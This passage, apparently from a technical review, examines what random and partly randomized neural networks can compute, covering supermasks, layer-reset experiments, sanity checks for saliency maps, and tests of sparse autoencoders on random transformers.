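Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding. However, that encoding is itself learned and large, with 90,000 to 627,000 trained parameters depending on the task, while another 25.2 million parameters stayed frozen. The results therefore show that learned embeddings can combine the operations of random blocks into an algorithm, but not that the random network was biased toward that algorithm over others.

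The trained embeddings concentrated the computation in a small part of the activation space. In the modular addition model, ten well-chosen directions accounted for 64 percent of the variation after the first layer, while the ten most variable units accounted for only 3 percent, so a search for a few important units would probably have missed the mechanism.

The method worked poorly for tasks that need many directions or a lot of storage. When the models had to memorize 262,144 random associations, fully trained transformers stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while random ones stored 0.41. On simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trained parameters did only as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The random model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together.

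*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) leaves the embeddings random too. It proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts an output by averaging known outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar. Because nothing in the transformer is trained, the information about the task has to be in the prompt.

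### How much information a selection can add

Selecting parts of a network is a form of training, because the labels determine which parts remain. Instead of deleting connections, Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, select one of K fixed random values for each connection. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.0 percent with two values per connection and 98.2 percent with eight. As K grows, selecting a value becomes more like setting the weight freely.

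The number of alternatives limits how much information a selection can add: choosing one of M possibilities carries at most log₂ M bits. A mask that keeps or deletes each of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possibilities, so it can carry up to a million bits. A circuit search that chooses 30 of a network's 305 edges (the connections between its components) has about 2^138 possibilities, so its choice can carry up to about 138 bits.

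| Selection | Maximum information in bits |
|---|---|
| Any subset of 1,000,000 weights | 1,000,000 |
| Exactly 10 percent of 1,000,000 weights | about 469,000 |
| Any subset of the 266,000 weights in the MNIST network of Zhou and colleagues | 266,000 |
| 30 of 305 edges | about 138 |
| 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small | about 95 |

The MNIST training set in that experiment had 55,000 images. Each image's label is one of ten digits and takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to store, so all the labels take about 183,000 bits. The mask therefore had enough capacity to store every label, whereas 138 bits could store only 41 of them.

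Compression methods can use this capacity. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask and the random number generator's seed are enough to reconstruct a masked network. *LotteryCodec* (2025) compresses each image by searching a random network for a representation of it. The random weights are drawn independently of the image, so the representation's information about the image cannot come from them.

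The accuracies above are for images that the search never used, so supermasks do more than memorize labels. Testing on new examples can therefore rule out memorization, but it can't rule out that the search created the mechanism.

The number of bits also gives a rough idea of how often a search could succeed by luck. Suppose each of the 2^138 edge selections answered 100 yes-or-no questions by independent coin flips. About 2^38 of them, or 275 billion, would answer every question correctly. With 1,000 questions, the expected number of perfect selections would be practically zero. Real circuits share components, so their answers are not independent, and no search tries every selection. The number of bits also limits only the information added by choosing edges, and the random network may already supply some of what the task needs. If it preserves word choice, it might need very few extra bits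 to classify some reviews correctly.

### Why fine selection and optimization raise the risk

Deleting individual weights instead of whole units gives a search more combinations to try and also lets it build new features. Removing some of a unit's input weights can change what the unit computes, whereas removing the whole unit just takes away one of the random network's existing features. A unit with three input weights has eight possible versions, since each weight can be kept or deleted.

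Malach and colleagues proved that deleting individual weights from a random network can achieve more than deleting whole units. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting units is about as powerful as training only a linear readout on random features. Even to approximate a single ReLU unit, the number of features or the size of the readout weights may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Deleting individual weights from a slightly deeper random network avoids this limit.

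A search method can fail to find an accurate subnetwork even when the random network contains one. Christopherson and colleagues compared several methods for deleting 90 percent of the weights from the same random networks. Random deletion gave 8.9 percent accuracy on FashionMNIST. SNIP, which ranks the weights once by how strongly the error depends on them, gave 9.5 percent. Edge-popup, which repeatedly adjusts its selection to reduce the error, gave 77.7 percent. All three methods could choose from the same subnetworks, so the difference came from how they searched.

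The risk that a circuit search will find a working subnetwork in random weights also depends on what the search optimizes. Many searches look for a subset that reproduces the full network's output. If the full network is random, that output is useless for the task, and so is a circuit that reproduces it perfectly. A search that rewards correct answers can instead improve on the full network by deleting the parts that interfere, as edge-popup does. Researchers have tested this risk by running circuit-search algorithms on networks whose weights they had shuffled. The risk should be greatest for methods that learn a mask over individual weights and score it by correct answers, because this is the same procedure as learning a supermask.

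## Experiments that randomize part of a trained network

Randomizing one part of a trained network is the reverse of a supermask search, which looks for a part that works within a random network. Researchers either restore a layer's exact starting weights (re-initialization) or draw new random ones (re-randomization), then measure performance without further training. The two resets can give very different results, even though both replace the layer's trained weights with untrained ones.

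### Resetting one layer of an image classifier

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced both tests in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and an output layer for the ten MNIST digits. Re-randomizing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Re-initializing the first layer also reduced accuracy severely, but re-initializing any later layer had little effect.

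*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the test on 100 MNIST networks with five hidden layers of 512 units. The intact networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after resetting one layer.

| Layer reset | Re-initialized | Re-randomized |
|---|---|---|
| First | −39.9 | −86.9 |
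| Second | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| Third | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| Fourth | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| Fifth | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| Final | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Both columns use random weights from the same distribution, and neither set of weights contains information about digits. The difference probably comes from the later layers. Training started from the initial weights, so these layers learned to use the features those weights produce, and freshly drawn weights produce different features.

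Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship in the small MNIST network between a layer's tolerance and how far its weights had moved during training. Width mattered more, with the later layers of wider networks being more tolerant, though less so on CIFAR-10, which is harder. They concluded that a wide network on an easy task can rely on its trained first layer and use the rest as random nonlinear projections.

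In ResNets, the sensitive blocks were spread through the network. Many were the first block of a stage, where the image resolution changes and the skip connection can't copy its input. Most other blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates the output of these blocks, which fits the earlier calculation of how little a random block changes the signal.

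Zhang and colleagues found that an MNIST network could tolerate having certain layers reset one at a time, but its performance broke down when they reset all of those layers together. Resetting every other layer preserved performance much better, so about half the layers could be random at once. Testing layers one at a time therefore can't show that a whole group of layers is unnecessary.

### Random blocks compared with no blocks

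A network may tolerate a random block because the block does something useful or because the skip connection is enough without it. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained two further versions of each ResNet. One froze every block except the first in each stage at its initial weights, and the other omitted those same blocks. They make up 12 of the 16 blocks in the standard ResNet50, 29 of 33 in ResNet101 and 46 of 50 in ResNet152. The table gives error rates in percent.

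| Task and network | All blocks trained | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The last column repeats because removing the blocks reduces all three designs to the same small network.

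On ImageNet, the full ResNet152 has an error rate 9.76 points below that of the small network. The version with frozen blocks achieves 5.75 points of that improvement, or 59 percent. Random blocks therefore did useful computation in this network, presumably by giving the trained layers more nonlinear features to choose from. In ResNet50, however, the error rate was 2.86 points higher with the blocks frozen than with them removed. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this exception, and they don't report how much the results for the frozen and removed versions varied across training runs. On CIFAR-10, the frozen blocks made almost no difference in the two deeper networks.

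Even in the ResNet152 experiment, the remaining layers trained around the frozen random blocks from the start, so they could learn what inputs to give the blocks and how to use their outputs. The result therefore doesn't show that random blocks are useful by themselves. Zhong and Andreas's trained embeddings adapted to random transformers in the same way.

Transformers can also learn a task while some of their parts stay random, but which parts can stay random depends on the task. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) froze either the attention or the MLP blocks of small transformers at random weights and trained everything else. On modular addition, the standard model reached 100 percent accuracy with random attention but averaged 3.9 percent with random MLP blocks. On a histogram task, accuracy was above 96 percent either way. Random MLP blocks don't always prevent a model from learning modular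 addition, since Zhong and Andreas's wide models solved it with both the attention and the MLP blocks frozen.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze only the query and key weights. The models still formed specialized circuits and did well at language modeling. An attention head in such a circuit may be necessary for the circuit's behavior even though training never changed the weights that direct the head's attention.

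A random component can be useful for a reason that has little to do with learning. In *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging* (2026), a random transformer layer helps classify sleep stages by smoothing over neighboring stretches of a recording. These usually belong to the same stage, so smoothing stabilizes the predictions. One layer with eight heads worked best, and adding more layers did not help.

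### Resets in speech, vision and language models

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) tested Conformers, which are speech-recognition transformers with added convolutions. The models had between 10 and 119 million parameters and 16 or 17 encoder layers, which were reset one at a time. Re-initialization usually caused slightly fewer word errors than re-randomization, but the pattern across layers was similar. Larger models had more layers that tolerated a reset. In the largest, randomizing any one of several layers left the word error rate close to normal in all five training runs. The researchers suggest that skip connections may help maintain the predictions.

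Which layers tolerate a reset also depends on how the network was trained. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared 50 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture and training images but different training methods. They re-randomized one layer at a time and measured how far the output probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. For one convolutional layer, the shift averaged 36 percent across the networks but reached 95 percent in a network trained with a particular image-mixing method. No layer was dispensable in all 50 networks, so a reset result from one trained network may not hold for another with the same architecture.

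For language models, Mason-Williams and colleagues used Pythia-1B, whose initial weights are public. They reset one weight matrix at a time and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. The intact model scored 47.7 percent. The table gives averages over the model's layers, in percent.

| Matrix reset | Re-initialized | Re-randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys and values | 42.2 | 41.6 |
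| Attention output | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| First MLP matrix | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| Second MLP matrix | 41.1 | 41.0 |

In the MNIST networks, replacing trained weights with a fresh random draw did far more damage than restoring their initial values. In Pythia, the two differ by at most about one point. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this difference meaningful, but it is smaller than the standard errors in every row. Skip connections probably explain most of the contrast with MNIST, because resetting a matrix in Pythia changes only what one block adds to the residual stream.

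Resetting the first MLP matrix did the most damage. A likely reason is that the second matrix keeps its trained weights, so it converts meaningless hidden activations into learned content and adds that to the residual stream at full strength. The damage also varied widely between layers. The standard error of 3.1 points for this matrix implies a standard deviation of about 12 points across Pythia's 16 layers, so the damage in some layers must have been much greater than the average.

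The choice of random values also matters. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the weight values in single layers of three language models. In middle and late layers, replacements that preserved the weights' order from smallest to largest kept perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, within 1.1 times its normal value. Replacements that broke the order did more damage in every layer tested. In the worst case, randomizing one late layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, raised its perplexity to 665,943.

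### Lost information and changed code

Lost information alone can't explain the SmolLM2 result. The model's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would yield a perplexity of about 49,000 without using any information about the text. The measured perplexity was more than 13 times higher, which means that the model strongly favored wrong tokens. The later layers were still computing, but on activations unlike those they were trained to process.

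Mason-Williams and colleagues found more direct evidence in the MNIST networks. They compared the outputs of intact networks and networks with one layer re-initialized using the Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of outputs to match the other as closely as possible. Re-initializing the first layer gave a distance of 0.34 and left accuracy at about 57 percent. Re-initializing the final layer gave a smaller distance, 0.22, but reduced accuracy to chance. The final layer's outputs still arranged the images much as before, but the directions no longer corresponded to the correct digits.

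A small example shows how re-randomizing a component differs from other kinds of ablation. A network receives two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1, and should answer "yes" when a is +1. A trained component computes h = 2 + a. A later layer receives h from the component and b through a skip connection. It computes the score h − 2 + 0.5b and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose re-randomizing the component gives h = −0.8a + 0.3b.

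We can then insert an adapter between the component and the later layer. The adapter multiplies h by one trained number and adds another, while everything else stays frozen.

| Value of h that the later layer receives | Scores for (a, b) = (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) | Right answers | Right answers with the best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 2 + a | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
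| Zero | −1.5, −2.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean, 2 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Resampled, 3 or 1 at random | Depend on the draw | 2 of 4 on average | 2 of 4 on average |
| Re-randomized, −0.8a + 0.3b | −2.0, −3.6, −0.4, −2.0 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

All four interventions reduce accuracy to 50 percent, but only re-randomization leaves information about *a* in the component's output. After re-randomization, an adapter that multiplies *h* by −1.25 and adds 2 changes the scores to 1.125, 0.875, −0.875 and −1.125, all on the correct side of zero. Zero and mean ablation replace the output with the same value for every input, and resampling replaces it with a value unrelated to the current input, so no adapter can restore the accuracy.

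The result also depends on which random weights are drawn. If the new weights had happened to give h = 3a, the network would have answered every question correctly without an adapter. An experimenter who re-randomizes a component should therefore try several draws.

If the skip connection had carried 4a instead of 0.5b, all four interventions would have left every answer correct. The trained component would still have computed a, but the network would not have needed it.

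### Retraining a readout or an adapter

Randomizing a layer in a real network can destroy information or only change how it is encoded. We can distinguish these cases by freezing the whole network and training one small map after the randomized layer. A linear readout tests whether the answer can be decoded linearly from that layer's output. This test can fail even for a trained early layer, because the later layers have not yet processed its output. A linear adapter feeds its output to the original later layers, which finish the computation.

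Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a measure that suits this purpose. Let r(x) be the activations that the new lower layers produce for input x, and let A be the remaining layers of the original network. With the error measured on the network's task,

stitching penalty = (lowest error of A(s(r(x))) over all simple maps s) − (error of the original network)

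A penalty near zero means that a simple translation is enough for the later layers to use the new activations. If the experimenter replaces a square weight matrix W with a random invertible matrix R, and no nonlinearity follows, the linear map WR⁻¹ restores the original output exactly. If a ReLU follows R, a linear map can usually only approximate the original output.

Bansal and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random initializations. Connecting the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of another can fail even if the two differ only in the order of their units. With a trained linear adapter between them, the joined networks had error rates within about 3 percentage points of the originals, so the lower layers had learned similar information but encoded it differently.

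They also replaced the lower layers with those of an untrained network. The penalty was large, especially when they replaced many layers. The adapter was the same kind as before, so it evidently couldn't learn the task by itself. This suggests that the later layers can't use the output of a deep stack of random layers, even after a linear translation. That output may still contain the information they use, but extracting it could require a nonlinear map. Because the experiment randomized all the lower layers together, it also doesn't show what an adapter could recover after a single random layer.

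Three precautions help in interpreting an adapter that succeeds:

- Connect the same adapter to the random layer's input. If it works just as well there, the random layer has only passed the signal on. In the example above, an adapter that received a directly would also have answered every question correctly.
- Keep the later layers frozen. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning all of them can fail to distinguish a trained lower network from a random one.
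- Check whether the adapter is translating or inventing. *Model Stitching* (2023) warns that an adapter may learn to produce generic features that make the later layers give the desired answer.

If the whole model keeps training after a reset, it can rebuild what the reset removed. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) re-initialized strong induction heads during training, and the model ended up with more of them than it would have had without the resets.

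### When accuracy survives a reset

What a network computes can change with little effect on its accuracy. Re-initializing the fifth layer of the MNIST networks lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, but it raised the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence, by 0.36. The effect was larger when Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced blocks in all four stages of a CIFAR-10 network at each evaluation. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 90.1 to 88.2 percent, but accuracy on images altered by a weak attack designed to cause errors rose from 8.5 to 69.1 percent. Such attacks exploit details of the network's function, and those details evidently changed with the random blocks.

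A layer can also be important to a network that tolerates having it re-initialized. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained networks to move simulated robot arms to a target. Each network had a recurrent layer, and nearly all the networks tolerated re-initializing it well. Dai and colleagues then mean-ablated the layer by holding its internal state at its average value.

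For networks trained with ordinary visuals, this made little difference. In one group that controlled an arm called Fetch, the success rate fell from 100 to 98.8 percent. For networks trained with randomly changing colors and textures, the drop was much larger, from 98.3 to 65.8 percent in the corresponding Fetch group. The ablation shows that these networks used the changing state of the recurrent layer. The reset suggests that the layer's initial random weights were good enough to produce a useful state, as in echo state networks.

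## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders applied to randomized models

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Researchers use these maps to check, for example, whether a network recognized a bird by the bird itself or by the branch under it. The maps can only help with this if they depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing trained networks and comparing the maps before and after. In 2025, another group applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for meaningful features inside language models.

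### Which saliency maps changed

The simplest saliency method computes the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Most of the other methods in the study modify this gradient:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does much the same, but averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one.
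- Guided Backprop sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the input.
- GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to add detail.

Adebayo and colleagues re-randomized Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

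| Method | Effect of randomizing from the top down |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The signs changed, but the object's outline remained visible |
| Guided Backprop, Guided GradCAM | The map changed very little |

Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. The first version of the paper described Guided Backprop as completely unaffected by randomization. In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues explain that randomizing the lower layers distorts Guided Backprop's maps, although the map from a fully random network still looks much like the input image.

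The result in the middle row of the table depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the maps' values. Suppose 80 percent of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, and we multiply the image by two independent sets of random gradients. The two products have a correlation of zero. If we compare only their absolute values, the correlation rises to about 0.58, because both maps are zero wherever the image is zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, while the unsigned maps stayed similar and still visibly showed the bird in the image.

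Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can outline objects. Take a row of pixels that goes from brightness 1 to brightness 5, and a random filter with weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.5. At each position, a unit applies these weights to a pixel and its two neighbors, followed by a ReLU, and the network adds up the results. Where the brightness is even, all the units are active, and each pixel's gradient is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5, or 0.3. The unit centered on the first bright pixel receives 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 5, or −0.9, so the ReLU turns it off and its weights drop out of the nearby gradients:

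| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The map highlights the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derived this effect for a one-layer network with random 3-by-3 filters. They also found that the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, closely resembled Guided Backprop maps. Edges often coincide with the object that a person expects the network to use, so a plausible map is weak evidence that the network learned to use that object.

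In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on images of digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95 percent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and GradCAM maps differed from those of properly trained networks, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

### What survives when the top layers are random

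A faithful map may stay similar after a reset because much of the network's computation stays the same. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, after two ways of scoring saliency maps gave conflicting results. In an occlusion test, they blurred the regions that a map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn. But Guided Backprop and LRP scored poorly on the randomization test.

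Binder and colleagues give several reasons why top-down randomization changes saliency maps less than one might expect. One is that if the lower layers ignore part of an image, the layers above can't respond to it, whether those layers are trained or random. After they randomized all but the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake were still unimportant in the LRP maps.

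Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random layer receives two equally large groups of activations, one with activations ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. If the strong activations are only three times as large, this happens about 10 percent of the time. So although randomizing the weights changes what the unit computes, the image regions that most influenced it before are likely to do so afterward.

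Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. They then separated the part of an LRP map that passed through the skip connection from the part that passed through the weights. After they randomized a late layer, the skip-connection part was practically unchanged and dominated the map. Since the network's output had changed only partly, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

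The usual similarity score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), also biases the randomization test. SSIM compares small patches of two images and depends on their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise. Because the test rewards low similarity, a method that returned random noise for every network would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, which helps gradient maps score well for a reason unrelated to their accuracy.

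Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank methods. They acknowledge that their occlusion test is also imperfect, because blurred patches create unnatural images and other alterations could give different scores. Still, their explanation of the signal that survives randomization doesn't depend on which method scores best on the occlusion test.

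The choice of images also matters. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a correct map of a trained network and a map of a random network that responds to any bright shape will both highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined an object from one group of classes with an object from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient each highlighted both objects in a random network but only the espresso in the trained one. These results are example images, not measurements over a whole dataset, but they refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what a network has learned. They also make the test less useful for choosing between the two methods, since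 both can pass it.

### Repairs to the saliency test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both avoid top-down randomization, which leaves the lower layers' trained features in place until the end. The first test randomizes from the bottom up and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. Averaging made gradient maps look less sensitive to randomization, consistent with the argument about noise. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind explains a small part of the differences.

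The second test drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map's values become:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

Entropy here measures how widely the values spread over a set of bins. If a trained network's map spreads them evenly over four bins, its entropy is 2 bits. If randomizing the network spreads them evenly over eight, the entropy is 3 bits and the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues compared ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Even when every layer was random, no method's maps became as disordered as pure noise. Using this score assumes that a faithful map of a random network should be disordered. The edge example is a reason to doubt this, because it shows that a random network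 can respond to its input in an orderly way.

Another fix leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a random activation vector at a chosen layer. This 2020 method by Sixt and colleagues, described in a catalog of explanation tests from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), breaks the link between the lower layers and the explanation, which randomizing the weights does not do.

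### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder computes the coefficients z from x, and most of them are zero. The decoder stores the directions d. Researchers call each coefficient a latent and hope that it corresponds to one concept, such as days of the week. There are usually tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to generate a short description of each one from the passages where it is most active.

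To find out whether good descriptions show that the model learned something, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the whole procedure on random models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on the residual stream at different depths. Each model came in five versions:

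| Version | Token embeddings | Transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original initial values | Original initial values |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | New random values | New random values |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Trained | New random values |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the re-randomized versions, each matrix's values come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In all versions except the noise control, a token always has the same embedding, even if that embedding is random. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and could use 32 latents at a time. It had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had components.

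Heap and colleagues measured the quality of the descriptions by fuzzing. A language model receives a latent's description and some sentences with highlighted words, and judges whether the latent is active on those words. For a latent that responds to weekdays, highlighting "Tuesday" is correct and highlighting "shop" is incorrect. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a correct highlight gets a higher rating than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, using a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 both to write the descriptions and to judge the highlights.

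In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones in many settings. In the smallest models, however, the random versions had lower fuzzing scores. In general, the re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 version did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserved the size of the trained weights.

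The noise control shows that fuzzing doesn't give every SAE a high score regardless of its input, so the high scores on random models reflect something real in their activations. The transformer blocks in these models were untrained, so the scores can't reflect anything the blocks learned. In two of the three random versions, the embeddings were untrained too.

### Token entropy as a measure of abstractness

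A latent that responds only to the word "dog" is easy to describe and will get a high fuzzing score. A random transformer is also likely to contain such latents, because skip connections carry much of each token's embedding to the late layers. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens each latent responded to.

They collected the passages where a latent was most active and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The token entropy is the sum of −p · log₂ p over these tokens. A latent that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. A latent for an abstract idea, such as regret, should respond to many different words and have a higher entropy still.

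This measure separated the models that fuzzing had failed to separate:

| Version | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Randomized | Similar to trained | Usually lower, with no comparable rise |
| Noise control | Near 0.5 | High at every depth |

The rise in entropy with depth is consistent with later layers of a trained model representing more abstract features, but high entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction, because the noise control has it too. In that control, a token's embedding changes at every occurrence, so a latent can't respond consistently to one token and instead responds to a mixture of unrelated ones. Only the trained model had both high entropy in its late layers and descriptions that predicted when the latents would be active. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy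 as a direct measure of abstractness. A latent that responds only to the word "bank", and only when it means a riverbank, would have an entropy of 0, even though the model has to use context to identify that meaning.

### Do random networks preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for the high scores on random models. One is that the input already consists of sparse features and the random network preserves them. The other is that the random network makes its input sparser.

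The first explanation relies on superposition, in which a vector represents more features than it has components. This can work if only a few features are active at once. Let z be a list of mostly zero feature values, and let the input be x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the feature values z are the same and just as sparse. For example, if only the third feature is active, with a value of 2, then x is twice the third column of D and Wx is twice the third column of WD. An SAE trained on Wx can search for the new directions. This argument is exact only for linear layers. To include a nonlinearity, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random two-layer ReLU network. The plotted inputs formed arms, each corresponding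 to a single feature. The arms remained in the output, with fewer points between them, which suggested that the network had made the data sparser.

They tested the second explanation by training SAEs on the inputs and outputs of similar random networks. The inputs were either synthetic data with known sparse features or normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the noise. The difference was much smaller for the networks' outputs, so these were fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Pretrained GloVe word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

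Both explanations therefore have some support, and the paper doesn't settle which matters more in transformers. The latents in the noise control were nearly impossible to describe, which suggests that sparsity alone is not enough for a high fuzzing score. A latent probably has to respond to something that recurs in the text for a description to work, and the simplest candidate is a token with a fixed embedding. However, the control used trained blocks, so it doesn't directly show how random blocks would process noise.

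Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that automatic description scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models, so the two results may be compatible. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because its concepts tend to be rare and this rarity correlates with meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the same way. It also depends on the positions of several pieces, so it would not be easy to find in a random network that only preserves the latest move.

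Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to aggregate scores. Their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something more in trained transformers than in random ones, and an average over 100 latents can hide a minority that represent learned computations. The experiments also cover only one family of models and mainly use one model to write descriptions.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model

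In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and used a trained language model. Heap and colleagues had instead trained ordinary SAEs on random models. A high score on a random model is not evidence that the model learned the features. A trained model may well have learned features, but a high score from a partly random SAE is not evidence that the SAE found them.

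The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with SAEs of 73,728 latents trained on 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
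- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE, with about 160 active latents per token. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most predictive latent classifies texts, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

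| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
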